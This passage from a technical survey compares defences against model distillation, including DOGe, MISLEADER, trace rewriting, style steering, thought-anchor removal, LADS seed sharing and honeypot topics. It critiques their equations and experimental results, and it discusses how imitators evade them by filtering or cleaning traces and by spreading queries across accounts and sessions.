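ADS leaves the teacher's weights alone but needs the proxy for every token it writes. Li, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *DOGe*, build the defence into the teacher by retraining its last layer, which turns the model's internal state into a score for each token. They state the aim as a Stackelberg game, in which the provider chooses the layer's weights φ and the student responds:

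$$\max_{\phi}\;P_T(\phi)-\lambda\,P_S\big(\theta^*(\phi)\big)\quad\text{where}\quad \theta^*(\phi)\in\arg\min_{\theta}L_{\mathrm{distill}}(\theta;\phi)$$

P_T is the teacher's performance and P_S is the student's. The student's weights θ* best fit the teacher's outputs, and λ sets how much hurting the student matters relative to keeping the teacher accurate. This student tries to copy the teacher, but a real imitator wants a model that does well on the task and may stop copying if that works better.

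Solving the game exactly would mean training a new student after every change to φ. Li and colleagues simplify the student further by replacing it with one or two fixed proxies, which never learn from the teacher at all. They train the layer to keep producing correct text while moving its predictions away from the proxies':

$$L_{\mathrm{total}}=L_{\mathrm{SFT}}-\frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_\phi\,\|\,P_{\mathrm{proxy},i}\big)$$

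L_SFT is the ordinary training loss on correct responses, and N is the number of proxies. The second term applies only to reasoning tokens, so it does not act directly on the final answer. (The published formula has a plus sign, which would pull the teacher towards the proxies, but the accompanying text describes maximising the divergence.)

Distance from a proxy's predictions is a doubtful measure of harm. A student learns little from text it would have predicted anyway, and surprising text can teach it a lot if the text is correct. Li and colleagues assume that text far from the proxies' predictions will also be hard for other students to learn from. Their theorem that student performance falls depends on this assumption, so evidence that it does fall has to come from the experiments.

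Li and colleagues trained the last layer of the same DeepSeek teacher for 100 steps on arithmetic problems. The teacher gained 1.5 points on GSM8K and lost 2.4 on a science test. A small Llama student lost 12.9 points on GSM8K, and a small Gemma student lost 22.7 there and 39.0 on a test of common sense. The baseline for the students' losses is unclear, because they describe the comparison student in one place as distilled from the undefended teacher and in another as not distilled at all. If it was not distilled, the defended outputs made the students worse, but if it was, part of the loss is only the benefit that the students would have got from normal outputs.

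The defence is sensitive to λ. At 0.00001 it gave modest protection, at 0.00003 it gave the results above, and at 0.0001 both the teacher's and the student's performance fell to near zero. Li and colleagues report that a typical successful trace stays coherent but contains many expressions of doubt and redundant checks. Another language model judged 30 responses from each of four tests and rated between 19 and 31 per cent of them unnatural. Li and colleagues give no figure for the undefended teacher, so some of this unnaturalness may not come from the defence.

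DOGe did less well in a later test with a different teacher, where it harmed readers more than it harmed the imitator. Ngo and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Antidistillation is Cheap*, applied it to a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model at the highest strength they could use before the model's outputs collapsed. The later parts of the responses degenerated badly, but the early parts were intact, so a student trained on the responses still reached 91 per cent accuracy.

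### Simulating the imitator as it learns

In the MISLEADER defence for image classifiers, the simulated imitator does learn. Cheng and colleagues replace the original classifier f with a defended one, d, and train d against a simulated copy, s:

$$\min_{d}\max_{s}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\,L\big(f(x),d(x)\big)-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\tilde P}\,L\big(s(x),d(x)\big)\Big]$$

The first term keeps d close to the original on the provider's own kind of pictures, P. The second involves the pictures that an imitator might send, P̃. Because of the minus sign, the imitator benefits when the copy, s, matches d closely, and the provider benefits when d is hard to match. In each round, the program first gives s some training on the defended answers and then adjusts d in response.

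Here Cheng and colleagues simplify the imitator's queries. The provider cannot know which pictures an imitator will send, so they crop, flip and recolour the provider's own training pictures and use those. They also change what the provider is trying to prevent. Their original problem penalises a copy that agrees with the true classifier f, but the training formula penalises one that agrees with d. A copy could match d poorly and still be a good substitute for f.

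In Cheng and colleagues' defense, the provider trains three defended classifiers with different architectures and returns the average of their answers. They chose this design because they found that copies were less accurate when the copy and the defended model had different architectures. But the simulated imitator responds to each classifier separately, never to the average that a real imitator would see.

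The ensemble scored 95.46 per cent on CIFAR-10, slightly above the original classifier's 94.91. It lowered the accuracy of a copy trained on full probabilities from 87.36 to 40.70 per cent. For a copy trained only on the top class, accuracy fell from 84.67 to 71.04 per cent, compared with 73.93 under the best earlier defence. The imitators in these tests had no photographs and sent millions of synthetic pictures instead. Many of these have no correct label, which probably gave the provider more freedom to mislead. Cheng and colleagues report that their method also beat earlier defences, in many cases by more than five points, when the imitator used pictures resembling the classifier's training data.

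They also prove an upper limit on how much worse a copy trained on synthetic pictures can perform on real pictures than on synthetic ones. The limit grows with the distance between the two kinds of picture. They present this as a reason to expect the ensemble to work, but a higher limit allows a larger gap in performance without guaranteeing one.

### Rewriting the finished trace

A provider can also let the teacher reason normally and change the text afterwards. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (Ma, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to do this. In instruction-based rewriting, a second language model is told to rewrite the clean trace so that it remains useful but is less effective for training a student. Gradient-based rewriting directly optimises the harm to a student, much as ADS does. Ma and colleagues present instruction-based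 rewriting as more practical because a language model can judge what matters in the reasoning.

Their main result is the strongest in this line of work. Student accuracy fell from 57.7 to 8.6 per cent, while the teacher's accuracy rose from 88.8 to 91.6 per cent. Taken at face value, these figures mean that the provider gave its customers better answers that were of almost no use to an imitator.

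In the October 2026 version of *The Distillation Game*, Allouah and colleagues report that rewriting cut the median released trace from 240 words to 2. In the example of the man who drives 37,000 miles every four months, two words are enough to give the answer, "999,000 miles", but not to show any of the working. A test that marks only final answers would not detect this loss. The teacher's accuracy need not suffer, because the teacher can still reason at length before the rewriter shortens the text. But a student trained on bare answers learns to skip the steps it needs.

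The result is therefore mainly evidence that withholding the reasoning hurts a student, which providers that hide or summarise their traces already assume. It gives little support to the idea that a reader and an imitator can get different value from the same full explanation. To test that, researchers would have to measure the length and usefulness of the released reasoning as well as the accuracy of the answers.

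### Keeping the text fluent and the defence cheap

Several later defences try to fix the garbled text and slow generation of earlier ones. Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation*, note that under ADS a teacher can keep its score by giving the right final answer after incoherent reasoning. They freeze the teacher and train a small added module, an adapter, that corrects its token scores.

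As in ADS, the training signal comes from a slightly worsened proxy. Here the program makes the proxy worse at predicting the teacher's own traces, then trains the adapter to shift the teacher's probabilities towards the worsened proxy's. It considers only the tokens that the worsened proxy rates most likely, which should exclude the nonsense that an unrestricted search can find. Two other terms keep the adapted model's predictions close to the original teacher's and to those from one of its middle layers, which Dao and colleagues expect to favour smooth continuations.

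These aims can pull the adapter in opposite directions. If g_u is the gradient that preserves quality and g_a is the one that protects against imitation, each update follows g_u + w g_a, with

$$w=\max\Big(0,\;\kappa-\frac{\langle g_u,g_a\rangle}{\|g_a\|^2}\Big)$$

The fraction measures how much of the protective direction the quality gradient already contains. The weight w adds whatever is missing to reach the chosen level κ, so the quality terms cannot cancel the protection. After training, the provider no longer needs the proxy and can adjust the correction's strength with a single setting.

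On GSM8K, with the teacher at 79 to 80 per cent accuracy, the student reached 47.7 per cent under the adapter and 50.8 per cent under ADS. The adapter's larger advantage was speed, as a batch of responses took 31.5 seconds, compared with 89.2 under ADS and 25.8 with no defence. Its traces also scored higher for fluency. In a blind check of 50 traces from each method, the reasoning was strictly valid in 36 of the adapter's and 31 of ADS's, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

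The adapter's advantage over ADS was fragile. Dao and colleagues let the imitator discard the fifth of the traces that its own untrained model predicted least well. With the teacher's accuracy at about 79 per cent, this raised the student's accuracy under the adapter from 47.3 to 51.8 per cent, slightly above the 50.0 per cent under ADS. The adapter still limited imitation better than ADS at the two gentler settings. At least at higher strengths, its harm to the student seems to be concentrated in unusual traces, which an imitator can find without knowing how the defence works.

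Ngo and Chattopadhyay do without a proxy. They cite evidence that small models gain much of their reasoning ability from copying a teacher's style, and so they corrupt the style. They wrote instructions for four styles. In "scratchpad" the model thinks aloud informally, in "distractor" it first discusses something irrelevant, in "dead-end" it tries a wrong method before starting again, and in "jargon" it uses dense technical language. For each style, they compared the teacher's internal activations on 200 normal and 200 styled responses and took the average difference as a steering vector. During generation, the program adds this vector to the activation x at selected layers:

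$$\tilde{x}=x+\alpha\,\|x\|\,\hat v$$

where v̂ is the vector scaled to length one and α sets the strength. A secret key determines which style each request gets, so an imitator cannot easily learn to recognise a single pattern. Only users whom a separate detector has flagged get the altered responses.

Most students lost roughly 6 to 12 per cent of accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems. Ngo and Chattopadhyay found this comparable to the losses caused by ADS and DOGe, after filtering out responses that looped endlessly or had no final answer. Their method needed much less computation and produced fewer broken responses. The times and lengths below are for the same 20 arithmetic problems, and the fault rates are shares of responses in a larger comparison.

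| Defence | Total time (seconds) | Mean length (tokens) | Repetition loops | No final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 247 | – | – |
| ADS | 719 | 512 | 10.40% | 19.48% |
| DOGe | 1,107 | 1,465 | 4.46% | 4.91% |
| Style steering | 236 | 314 | 0.50% | 1.03% |

DOGe generates each token as fast as the undefended model, so its extra time comes almost entirely from longer responses.

Style is also easy to remove. An older paraphrasing program did not restore the traces' value for training, but a 14-billion-parameter language model did when told to delete irrelevant remarks and write plainly. Some of the rewritten traces were better for training than the teacher's ordinary ones, perhaps because the digressions had made the teacher write out more detail. The defence also depends heavily on the detector. Students did clearly worse only when at least 75 per cent of their training responses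 had an altered style, and at 50 per cent or below they did about as well as usual. Protected photographs similarly lost their effect when an imitator mixed them with clean ones.

### Protecting probabilities without changing the label

Ullah and Khojasteh (2026), in *ADS-C*, applied ADS to image classifiers and found that it hurt the provider more than the imitator. On CIFAR-100, one setting lowered the accuracy of the provider's model by 12.2 points and that of the imitator's by only 5.9. Classifiers often give almost all the probability to one class, so a weak penalty changes almost nothing. A stronger penalty changes the top class, first for the images on which the classifier was least confident, because ADS doesn't account for how close an image is to changing class.

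Their version sets the strength separately for each picture. Let gap_j be the difference in log-probability between the top class and a rival class j, and let c_j be the amount by which the penalty narrows that gap per unit of strength. The provider asks for strength λ but uses at most

$$\lambda(x)=\operatorname{clip}\Big(\min_{j:\,c_j>0}\frac{\mathrm{gap}_j-m}{c_j},\;0,\;\lambda\Big)$$

where m is a small safety margin and the clip keeps the result between zero and λ. If the closest rival is 4 units behind, the penalty closes 10 units of the gap per unit of strength, and m is 0.05, the strength cannot exceed 0.395. The top class then provably stays the same for every picture, so the classifier's accuracy does too. Customers who use the other probabilities, for instance to judge risk, still get distorted numbers.

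Even with this limit, the defence lowered the accuracy of students trained on the released probabilities by 29.6 points on CIFAR-10, 17.4 on CIFAR-100 and 13.3 on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes. Ullah and Khojasteh conclude that the defence reverses the incentive to train on the probabilities, and their figures support this. But an imitator can ignore the probabilities and train on the top class alone. On CIFAR-10, a student that did so reached 81.55 per cent with or without the defence, compared with 81.44 per cent for a student trained on the undefended probabilities and 51.80 per cent for one trained on the defended probabilities.

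## The case for defences that are hard to notice

Damaged traces harm a student only if the imitator trains the student on them. An imitator that notices the damage can discard a trace, ask the question again or clean the text, and the damage is often easy to notice. Hartman, Javaraman and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, examined traces that a DeepSeek model wrote under ADS for 2,470 mathematics problems. Repeated tokens filled 40.9 per cent of the text, and 59.5 per cent of the traces broke down into repetition, compared with 1.0 per cent without the defence. A short program could find most of the repetitive traces.

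Subtler changes can also reveal a defence. *DistillGuard* (2026) suggests, without testing it, that an imitator could send the same prompt several times, compare the replies to work out which defence it faces, and pick a countermeasure. In two examples from Allouah and colleagues, a student that could weight its own training data gave clean traces more weight than faulty ones. Hartman and colleagues conclude that the game should limit how visible a defence is as well as reward the harm it does. Customers read the traces too, so visible damage makes them trust the provider less even when no imitator is collecting the text.

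### A game with a limit on visibility

Hartman and colleagues start from the Stackelberg game used for data poisoning and change it in two ways. The saboteur studied by Lu and colleagues slips a few items into a trainer's own clean data. A provider writes every trace that the imitator collects, so no clean data enters the formula. The saboteur also knows what kind of model it is attacking, and a provider usually does not. The provider therefore prepares for whichever training option turns out best for the imitator:

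$$\max_{\tilde D\in\mathcal B}\;\inf_{\mathcal H\in\mathcal F}\;\mathbb E_{x}\Big[\mathcal L\big(h^*_{\mathcal H}(\tilde D);\,x\big)\Big]$$

D̃ is the altered set of traces, and B is the set of alterations the provider may choose from. F is the set of options open to the imitator, such as different model architectures. For each option H, h* is the model that best fits the altered traces, and L is that model's error on genuine data. The infimum is the lowest error across these options, and the provider tries to make even that error high. Solving this problem would guarantee the provider that no imitator using an option in F could get its error below the solution's value.

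The definition of B includes the limit on visibility. Ideally, a detector would classify the altered traces the same way as the originals. In practice, the provider can keep every change small, or choose a detector in advance and allow only traces that score below some threshold on it. The guarantee then depends on that detector, and an imitator with a better one may still find the defence.

No defence that works can be undetectable by every test, because training a student on the data and measuring its accuracy is itself a test. If no test could distinguish altered traces from ordinary ones, students trained on either would perform equally well. A hidden defence therefore relies on the imitator having only weaker tests, or having nothing to compare its student with. The second is realistic, since an imitator may have no undefended traces from the same teacher unless it collected some before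 the defence began.

ADS and DOGe are special cases of the game in which F contains only the provider's proxies. In ADS, one small step replaces the student's whole training, and B contains whatever the teacher can write at a given strength of tilt. In DOGe, B contains whatever the teacher can write after its last layer has changed, and distance from the proxies' predictions replaces the student's error. Both defences are designed to keep the teacher accurate, but neither limits how odd its reasoning may look.

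### Sentences that steer the reasoning

The provider cannot try every possible alteration. There are more than 10²³ ways to choose ten tokens to change in a 1,000-token trace, and the provider would have to train students to find out what each choice does. Changing single tokens also tends to fail, because strong random noise produces words that do not fit their neighbours and weak noise often leaves the teacher's choice of token unchanged. Hartman and colleagues therefore delete whole sentences, and they need a rule for choosing which.

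They take the rule from research on how models reason. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) looked for the sentences in a trace that most affect what follows. They studied 20 traces, averaging 144 sentences each, that a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model wrote for ten hard MATH problems. For each sentence, they had the model finish the trace 100 times from just after it and 100 times from just before it. From the second set, they kept only the runs in which the model replaced the sentence with one of a different meaning. They measured how much the sentence matters by the KL divergence between the two sets of final answers.

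Sentences that make a plan or express doubt scored higher than those that recall facts or calculate. One of the problems asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first reasons that each of the five digits takes four binary digits, which gives 20. The right answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 0110 in binary and its first zero drops out. A decision to check the count another way can change the answer, and it largely determines the arithmetic that follows. Bogdan and colleagues call such influential sentences thought anchors.

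Resampling every sentence 100 times would take too much computation for a provider with many customers, but a faster method uses the model's attention. As a language model writes, components called attention heads set how much weight it gives to each earlier token. Bogdan and colleagues averaged these weights over sentences and found that some heads, which they call receiver heads, concentrate on a few earlier sentences. They identified these heads by their kurtosis, a statistic that is high when a few values are far above the rest. Receiver heads attend mostly to planning, doubting and checking, and much less to calculation. However, the correlation between a sentence's attention score and its measured effect on later sentences was only 0.22, so this method will miss many influential sentences.

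In thought-anchor removal, after the teacher finishes its answer, the provider scores each sentence of the trace by the attention it receives and deletes up to k of the highest-scoring ones, leaving the final answer in place. *Protecting the Trace*, an earlier version of the work, introduced TraceGuard, a method that needs less computation. It deletes sentences that begin with words such as "Wait", "Alright" or "Hmm", without scoring attention.

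Both methods avoid the need for a proxy student by relying on an inference from one model to another. Bogdan and colleagues measured which sentences steer the model that writes the trace, and Hartman and colleagues assume that a student needs the same sentences to learn.

*Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2025) removes phrases like "Hmm" and "Wait" from a model's reasoning traces. Training a student model on such traces changes its weights most at tokens to which it assigned low probability, and these phrases stay improbable throughout training. Ding and colleagues thought that removing them would disrupt the student's learning with almost no loss to the reader. They also moved each intermediate conclusion ahead of its reasoning, an order that people can follow but that is hard for a model that generates text from left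 to right to imitate. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, a 32-billion-parameter student scored 46.88 per cent after training on the rewritten traces and 54.17 per cent after training on the originals. Most of the 31 people who compared the traces found the rewritten ones about as informative as the originals.

The two groups disagree about what the deleted words contribute. A phrase such as "Wait, I made a mistake" may carry so little information that a reader will not miss it, or it may be the only sign that the lines before it are wrong. Ding and colleagues use a small language model to rewrite the text, so it can reword the text around a missing phrase, whereas thought-anchor removal leaves a gap.

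### The bound on detectability

Hartman and colleagues prove a limit on how far deletion can move traces from ordinary text. They assume that the teacher is a Markov process of order m, which means that each token depends only on the m tokens before it. They also assume that every token in a fixed vocabulary has a probability of at least γ in any context. If the provider makes k separate cuts at positions fixed in advance, then

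$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_s\,\|\,P_0)\;\le\;k\,m\,\ln\frac{1}{\gamma}$$

where P_s is the distribution of the shortened traces and P_0 is that of ordinary traces of the same length.

In the proof, only the next m tokens after a cut are missing part of the context that produced them, and every later token looks normal. For each affected token, the probabilities in the shortened and ordinary traces differ by a factor of at most 1/γ, which adds at most ln(1/γ) to the divergence. The length of the deleted passage does not matter, and deleting two neighbouring sentences counts as one cut. Hartman and colleagues find the same linear growth when the provider adds random noise to the teacher's scores at k positions. The expected divergence is then at most kσ²/2, where σ² is the expected squared size of the noise at one position, summed over the vocabulary.

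The deletion bound supports making few cuts, but it is much too loose to show that a defence is hidden. With m = 100, γ = 0.001 and ten cuts, it allows a divergence of about 6,900 nats. The model in the first section's example diverged by only 0.51 nats, even though it gave full solutions much less often than before. Real language models can also use thousands of earlier tokens, which would raise the bound further.

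The assumption about γ is harder to meet than Hartman and colleagues suggest. They propose meeting it by restricting the model to its most likely tokens, as many providers do. But those tokens change with the context, so a cut can leave a word where the restricted model would never have written it, which makes the divergence infinite.

Thought-anchor removal also chooses its cuts after seeing the trace, based on its content. Hartman and colleagues account for this by adding the mutual information between the trace and the choice of cuts, which measures how much the text determines what the provider removes. An imitator might notice the pattern of cuts, since a reasoning model that never doubts or changes its plan is unusual.

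### What deletion did to students

Hartman and colleagues tested TraceGuard with a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek teacher and three small students. The table gives the students' accuracy, in per cent, on MATH and on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

| Student and test | Unaltered traces | Up to 10 sentences deleted | Up to 20 | Up to 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, MATH | 20.89 | 18.24 | 16.85 | 15.75 |
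| Gemma 3 1B, MATH | 20.13 | 18.15 | 16.60 | 15.81 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, MMLU | 49.20 | 49.05 | 45.30 | 38.20 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, MMLU | 36.96 | 36.15 | 33.20 | 31.65 |

The harm grows with the number of deletions. On MATH, the students lost between a fifth and a quarter of their accuracy at the strongest setting, which removed about 35 per cent of the text. ADS brought the Llama 3B student to a similar accuracy, 15.5 per cent, but it also cut the teacher's accuracy from 66.9 to 53.7 per cent. TraceGuard left the teacher's accuracy unchanged because it edits the trace after the teacher has finished.

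The students might have performed worse only because they had less text to learn from. To check, Hartman and colleagues deleted random sentences instead, and the Llama 3B student's accuracy on MATH fell much less. This is the best evidence that the choice of sentences matters.

The effect did not appear in every test. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, thought-anchor removal did not lower the accuracy of any of the three students. ADS did lower student accuracy, but the teacher's accuracy fell from 43.4 per cent to between 29.0 and 34.7. Neither defence had much effect on the smallest Llama student on MATH, perhaps because it had learned so little from the unaltered traces. Thought-anchor removal did lower the accuracy of a small Qwen student on another set of mathematics problems, while barely changing that of its 12-billion-parameter Gemma teacher.

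### Imitators that ask again

A defence meant to be hard to notice should be tested against an imitator that is looking for it. Hartman and colleagues let an imitator ask the DeepSeek teacher each MATH problem four times and keep one response. The imitator's first strategy was to discard wrong answers and keep the longest remaining response, on the theory that the longest trace had lost the least. Its second strategy was adapted to each defence. Against thought-anchor removal, it again preferred long responses but skipped any that were cut off or repetitive. Against ADS, which tends to pad traces with loops, it preferred short responses. It then stripped out repeated tokens. The table shows the percentage accuracy of a small Gemma student when the researchers made it commit to an answer.

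| Defence | One response per problem | Longest correct of four | Adapted choice, with cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thought-anchor removal, k = 10 | 11.85 | 11.94 | 9.03 |
| ADS | 7.94 | 10.97 | 10.52 |

Asking again undid part of the harm from ADS but none of the harm from thought-anchor removal, which Hartman and colleagues take as a sign that their method is robust. But the imitator's best result against ADS was still about a point lower than its best against thought-anchor removal, so ADS protected more at these settings.

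The defence may also have done little harm for the imitator to undo. The comparison can't measure that harm because it includes no student trained on undefended traces. In the TraceGuard test, deleting up to ten sentences had lowered the MATH score of a Gemma student of the same size by only two points. Each figure comes from a single training run, so small differences are weak evidence.

An imitator that only chooses among the four responses is further limited because the provider has cut the same kinds of sentence from all of them. It might do better by restoring those sentences. A language model like the one that undid Ngo and Chattopadhyay's style changes could probably supply a missing "Let me check this another way", but Hartman and colleagues' imitator did not do this.

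### What readers lose

The teacher's accuracy does not measure damage to the explanation, so Hartman and colleagues used another language model, Qwen 3 8B, to rate from 1 to 5 how usable each trace was as an example of good reasoning, whether or not its answer was right. They also measured perplexity, which is higher when a language model predicts a text less well.

On MATH, the average rating fell from 4.62 for unaltered traces to 2.56 at k = 30, and perplexity rose 2.75-fold. On GSM8K, the rating fell as low as 1.06, close to the bottom of the scale. Arithmetic traces are usually short, so a large k probably removes most of what they contain. Light deletion leaves traces more readable. On MMLU-Pro, deletion at k = 10 lowered the rating from 4.42 to 3.67, whereas the mildest ADS setting lowered it to 1.89. But at k = 30, deletion lowered the rating to 1.96 and raised perplexity to 14 times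 its normal level. The students on that test did no worse, so deletion made the traces harder to read without protecting the provider.

These ratings are evidence against the claim that deleting thought anchors preserves coherence "by construction". They also count against the defence by its own standard, because an imitator can run the same judge, or measure perplexity, on everything it collects. At low k the imitator would find little, but the defence would also do little harm to the students. The settings that harm students more produce traces that a small, freely available model rates as poor.

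### An illustration of the game

The experiments illustrate the max-min problem without solving it. A solution would require searching over the permitted alterations, but thought-anchor removal applies one fixed rule with a k that the provider sets by hand. A solution would also require finding the best imitator in the whole list F, but Hartman and colleagues trained only a handful of small students, and an option they did not try might learn well from the same traces. The method needs no proxy, which is a practical advantage because the provider does not have to guess the student's architecture, but this does not show that the method works against every architecture.

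The provider also did not have to keep its changes below a fixed limit on visibility. Hartman and colleagues measured detectability after the deletions, partly by comparing each trace with its original in vocabulary and meaning. TraceGuard did far better than ADS on these comparisons. But an imitator never sees the originals, so it would want a classifier trained to recognise shortened traces, like the detector that Radiya-Dixit and colleagues built for altered photographs. It could make training examples by deleting sentences from an open model's output.

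Libon and colleagues argue that whether such a defence works has no definite answer until someone specifies what the imitator can do. In this game, that means listing the architectures, detectors and repairs available to the imitator. Four queries per problem and a simple filter cover only a small part of that list.

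## The case for acting across many queries

Every defence described so far changes the text that customers read. Diao, Gai and colleagues (2026) object in *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* that this leaves honest users worse off, and the damaged traces in the previous sections support their objection. A clear worked solution helps a reader and a student model for much the same reasons. But a customer usually needs one good answer, while an imitator needs thousands. A provider can therefore leave each answer alone and try to make the whole collection less informative, or more expensive or riskier to gather.

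### Answers that share their randomness

Diao and colleagues consider an imitator that spreads its questions over many accounts so that no account looks unusual. Their defence, lossless anti-distillation sampling (LADS), leaves the model and its probabilities unchanged and controls only the random draws. The model G computes an answer x = G(q, ε) from the prompt q and random numbers ε. A program generates ε from a starting value called a seed. Normally each request gets a fresh seed, but under LADS the provider picks it.

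The provider first sorts prompts into groups, or buckets, by meaning. For each account, it counts how many prompts have fallen into each bucket. The seed depends only on the bucket i and on the account's count for that bucket, a[i]:

$$s=\mathrm{SG}(i,\,a[i])$$

SG is a secret function that never gives the same seed to two different pairs. An account that asks three similar questions uses three different seeds, so its answers vary as much as usual and follow the model's ordinary probabilities. A second account that asks three similar questions gets the same three seeds in the same order.

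Suppose a model solves a problem by algebra 50 per cent of the time, with a diagram 30 per cent of the time and by trial and error 20 per cent of the time. An imitator sends the problem once from each of ten accounts. With ordinary sampling, the chance that it gets at least one solution by trial and error is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 per cent. Under LADS, all ten accounts use the bucket's first seed and get the same solution, so the chance is only 20 per cent. A customer with a single account still has the original 50, 30 and 20 per cent chances of getting each type of solution.

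Diao and colleagues first analyse a model that takes no prompts, with K accounts that each make T requests. Let L(θ) be a student's average loss on the collected answers and E(θ) its expected loss on fresh ones. If every loss lies between 0 and M, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\sup_{\theta}\,|L(\theta)-E(\theta)|\;\le\;2\,\mathfrak R_n+M\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where n is KT with ordinary sampling and T under LADS. The term ℜₙ, the Rademacher complexity, measures how well students of this kind could fit pure noise on n examples, and it typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. With 50 accounts, LADS therefore makes the limit about seven times as large (√50). As with the limit proved for MISLEADER, this alone does not show that students do worse, but here the conclusion is safe because averaging the loss over 50 copies of each answer gives the same result as averaging over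 one copy.

A second theorem covers models that take prompts. If the imitator's task spans N buckets, n becomes NT, and Diao and colleagues conclude that LADS works well when N is much smaller than K. This theorem is weaker evidence than the first. Answers to less similar prompts have less in common, which should help the student, yet the theorem's limit on the student's error rises as the buckets get cruder, because it includes a term that grows with the distance in meaning between a prompt and the centre of its bucket. The proof also assumes that a small change in the prompt changes the output only slightly, which is doubtful for text because one different word near the start of an answer can greatly change the rest.

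In the first experiment, a small image generator learned from a million pictures that a larger one had produced for 50 accounts. Diao and colleagues compared the small generator's pictures with real photographs using the Fréchet inception distance, which is lower when the statistics of two sets of pictures are more alike. The distance was 8.50 with ordinary sampling and 29.8 when the accounts shared all their randomness, but only 9.20 when they shared 70 per cent of it and the provider put 70 per cent of requests in the right bucket.

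The second experiment used text. A 397-billion-parameter Qwen model answered each problem in ten different wordings, and prompts from the same bucket shared a seed 70 per cent of the time. The table gives the students' accuracy in per cent. HumanEval is a set of programming problems.

| Test and student | Before training | Trained on ordinary answers | Trained on LADS answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama 8B | 43.59 | 73.39 | 62.72 |
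| GSM8K, DeepSeek-Math 7B | 23.70 | 73.16 | 60.13 |
| MATH, Llama 8B | 13.54 | 28.18 | 22.47 |
| MATH, DeepSeek-Math 7B | 6.20 | 32.66 | 27.57 |
| HumanEval, Qwen 7B | 56.70 | 71.95 | 65.20 |

LADS removed between 19 and 44 per cent of what the students gained from ordinary answers. This is a real loss for the imitator without harming a customer with one account, but the students still kept more than half of the benefit.

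An imitator might recover the rest by sending all ten wordings of a problem from the same account and giving each account its own topics. The seeds would then differ, and the answers would be independent again. Diao and colleagues expect this kind of evasion to be hard, because the imitator would have to work out the secret buckets. But a rough division by topic would probably be enough, and an account that asks only about geometry does not look suspicious.

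Some honest users are also worse off. Diao and colleagues acknowledge that researchers who test a model from many accounts would see less variety, and suggest that providers offer them separate access. "Lossless" also applies to each account on its own, so two pupils who ask for an essay on the same subject could hand in the same essay.

### Leading an imitator to useless knowledge

Dai and Dong (2026), in *Let Them Steal*, try to waste the imitator's questions. They define a "knowledge extraction game" in which the imitator has a query budget, B, and wants to copy the provider's model for a particular task. In the setup phase, the provider opens access to its model and prepares any defence. The imitator knows the task and the budget but not the defence. In the query phase, it asks B questions, each time choosing one about which its own model is most uncertain. In the evaluation phase, the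 provider compares the copy with the original on new questions. The imitator's advantage is

$$\mathrm{Adv}=U\big(f^{(B)}\big)-U\big(f^{(0)}\big)$$

where U is usefulness on the task, f⁽⁰⁾ is the imitator's model at the start and f⁽ᴮ⁾ is the same model after B questions. The imitator wins if its advantage exceeds a chosen threshold. The provider may not refuse or slow down any request, so it can only try to make the imitator spend its budget on answers that teach nothing useful.

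Dai and Dong's defence is a "honeypot" of 1,500 topics that are real but obsolete or irrelevant. One medical example is humoral pathology, the old theory that illness comes from an imbalance of bodily fluids. They kept a topic only if training on it barely improved a test model. The answer on each topic mentions three others from the honeypot and none from outside it. A program scores each session for signs of extraction, such as long questions, words like "define" and "explain", and sustained activity. Once the score passes a threshold, the provider adds a sentence mentioning a honeypot topic to each reply. Many imitators' programs pick out unfamiliar terms in a reply and ask about them next, so they ask about that topic and then keep asking about others in the honeypot.

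Dai and Dong state a lower limit on the share of the budget that this wastes. If the diversion begins at question t₀, when the imitator has F topics waiting on its list, and each added sentence contributes k honeypot topics, then

$$\mathbb E[\text{share of later questions wasted}]\;\ge\;1-\Big(1-\frac{k}{F+k}\Big)^{B-t_0}$$

They assume that the imitator's model is, on average, at least as uncertain about honeypot topics as about useful ones. This does not seem to be enough, because the right-hand side is the chance that at least one of B − t₀ random picks lands in the honeypot, which is usually much higher than the share of picks that land there. With F = 97, k = 3 and 100 questions left, the formula gives 95 per cent. An imitator that was equally uncertain about everything and picked at random would waste only about 60 per cent of its questions, even if every reply added three honeypot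 topics and no useful ones.

The experiments are better evidence. The provider's model was GPT-4.1, and the imitator trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with 500 questions. On a set of medical exam questions, the defence sent about three quarters of the imitator's queries to the honeypot, and the copy's agreement with the original fell from 62.3 to 54.1 per cent. Across five medical, financial and legal tests, average agreement fell from 44.0 to 37.8 per cent. None of the 8,242 exam questions that stood in for honest customers triggered the defence, but this was an easy test because suspicion builds up over a session. Among simulated heavy users, the 95th percentile of the suspicion score reached 0.57, just under the threshold of 0.6.

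Spreading the questions over many sessions removes most of the honeypot's effect. When the imitator split its 500 medical questions over two sessions, the loss of agreement shrank from 8.2 points to 5.1. With 20 sessions it was 1.1 points, give or take 1.4. An imitator that works through a fixed list of questions is hardly affected by the honeypot, because it never follows up on the replies. Scale is also a problem, since Dai and Dong estimate that 1,500 topics can absorb roughly 1,500 questions, and the campaigns that Anthropic reported involved millions.

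### Making users work for their answers

A provider can also make each query require more computation from the user. *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues, 2022) describes a system in which the user's computer has to solve a puzzle before it receives an answer from an image classifier. The server sends a string of characters, and the computer searches for an ending that makes a hash function (a program that scrambles text into a fixed number of bits) return a result starting with k zeros. This takes 2ᵏ attempts on average, so each extra zero doubles the work, but the server can check a solution with a single calculation.

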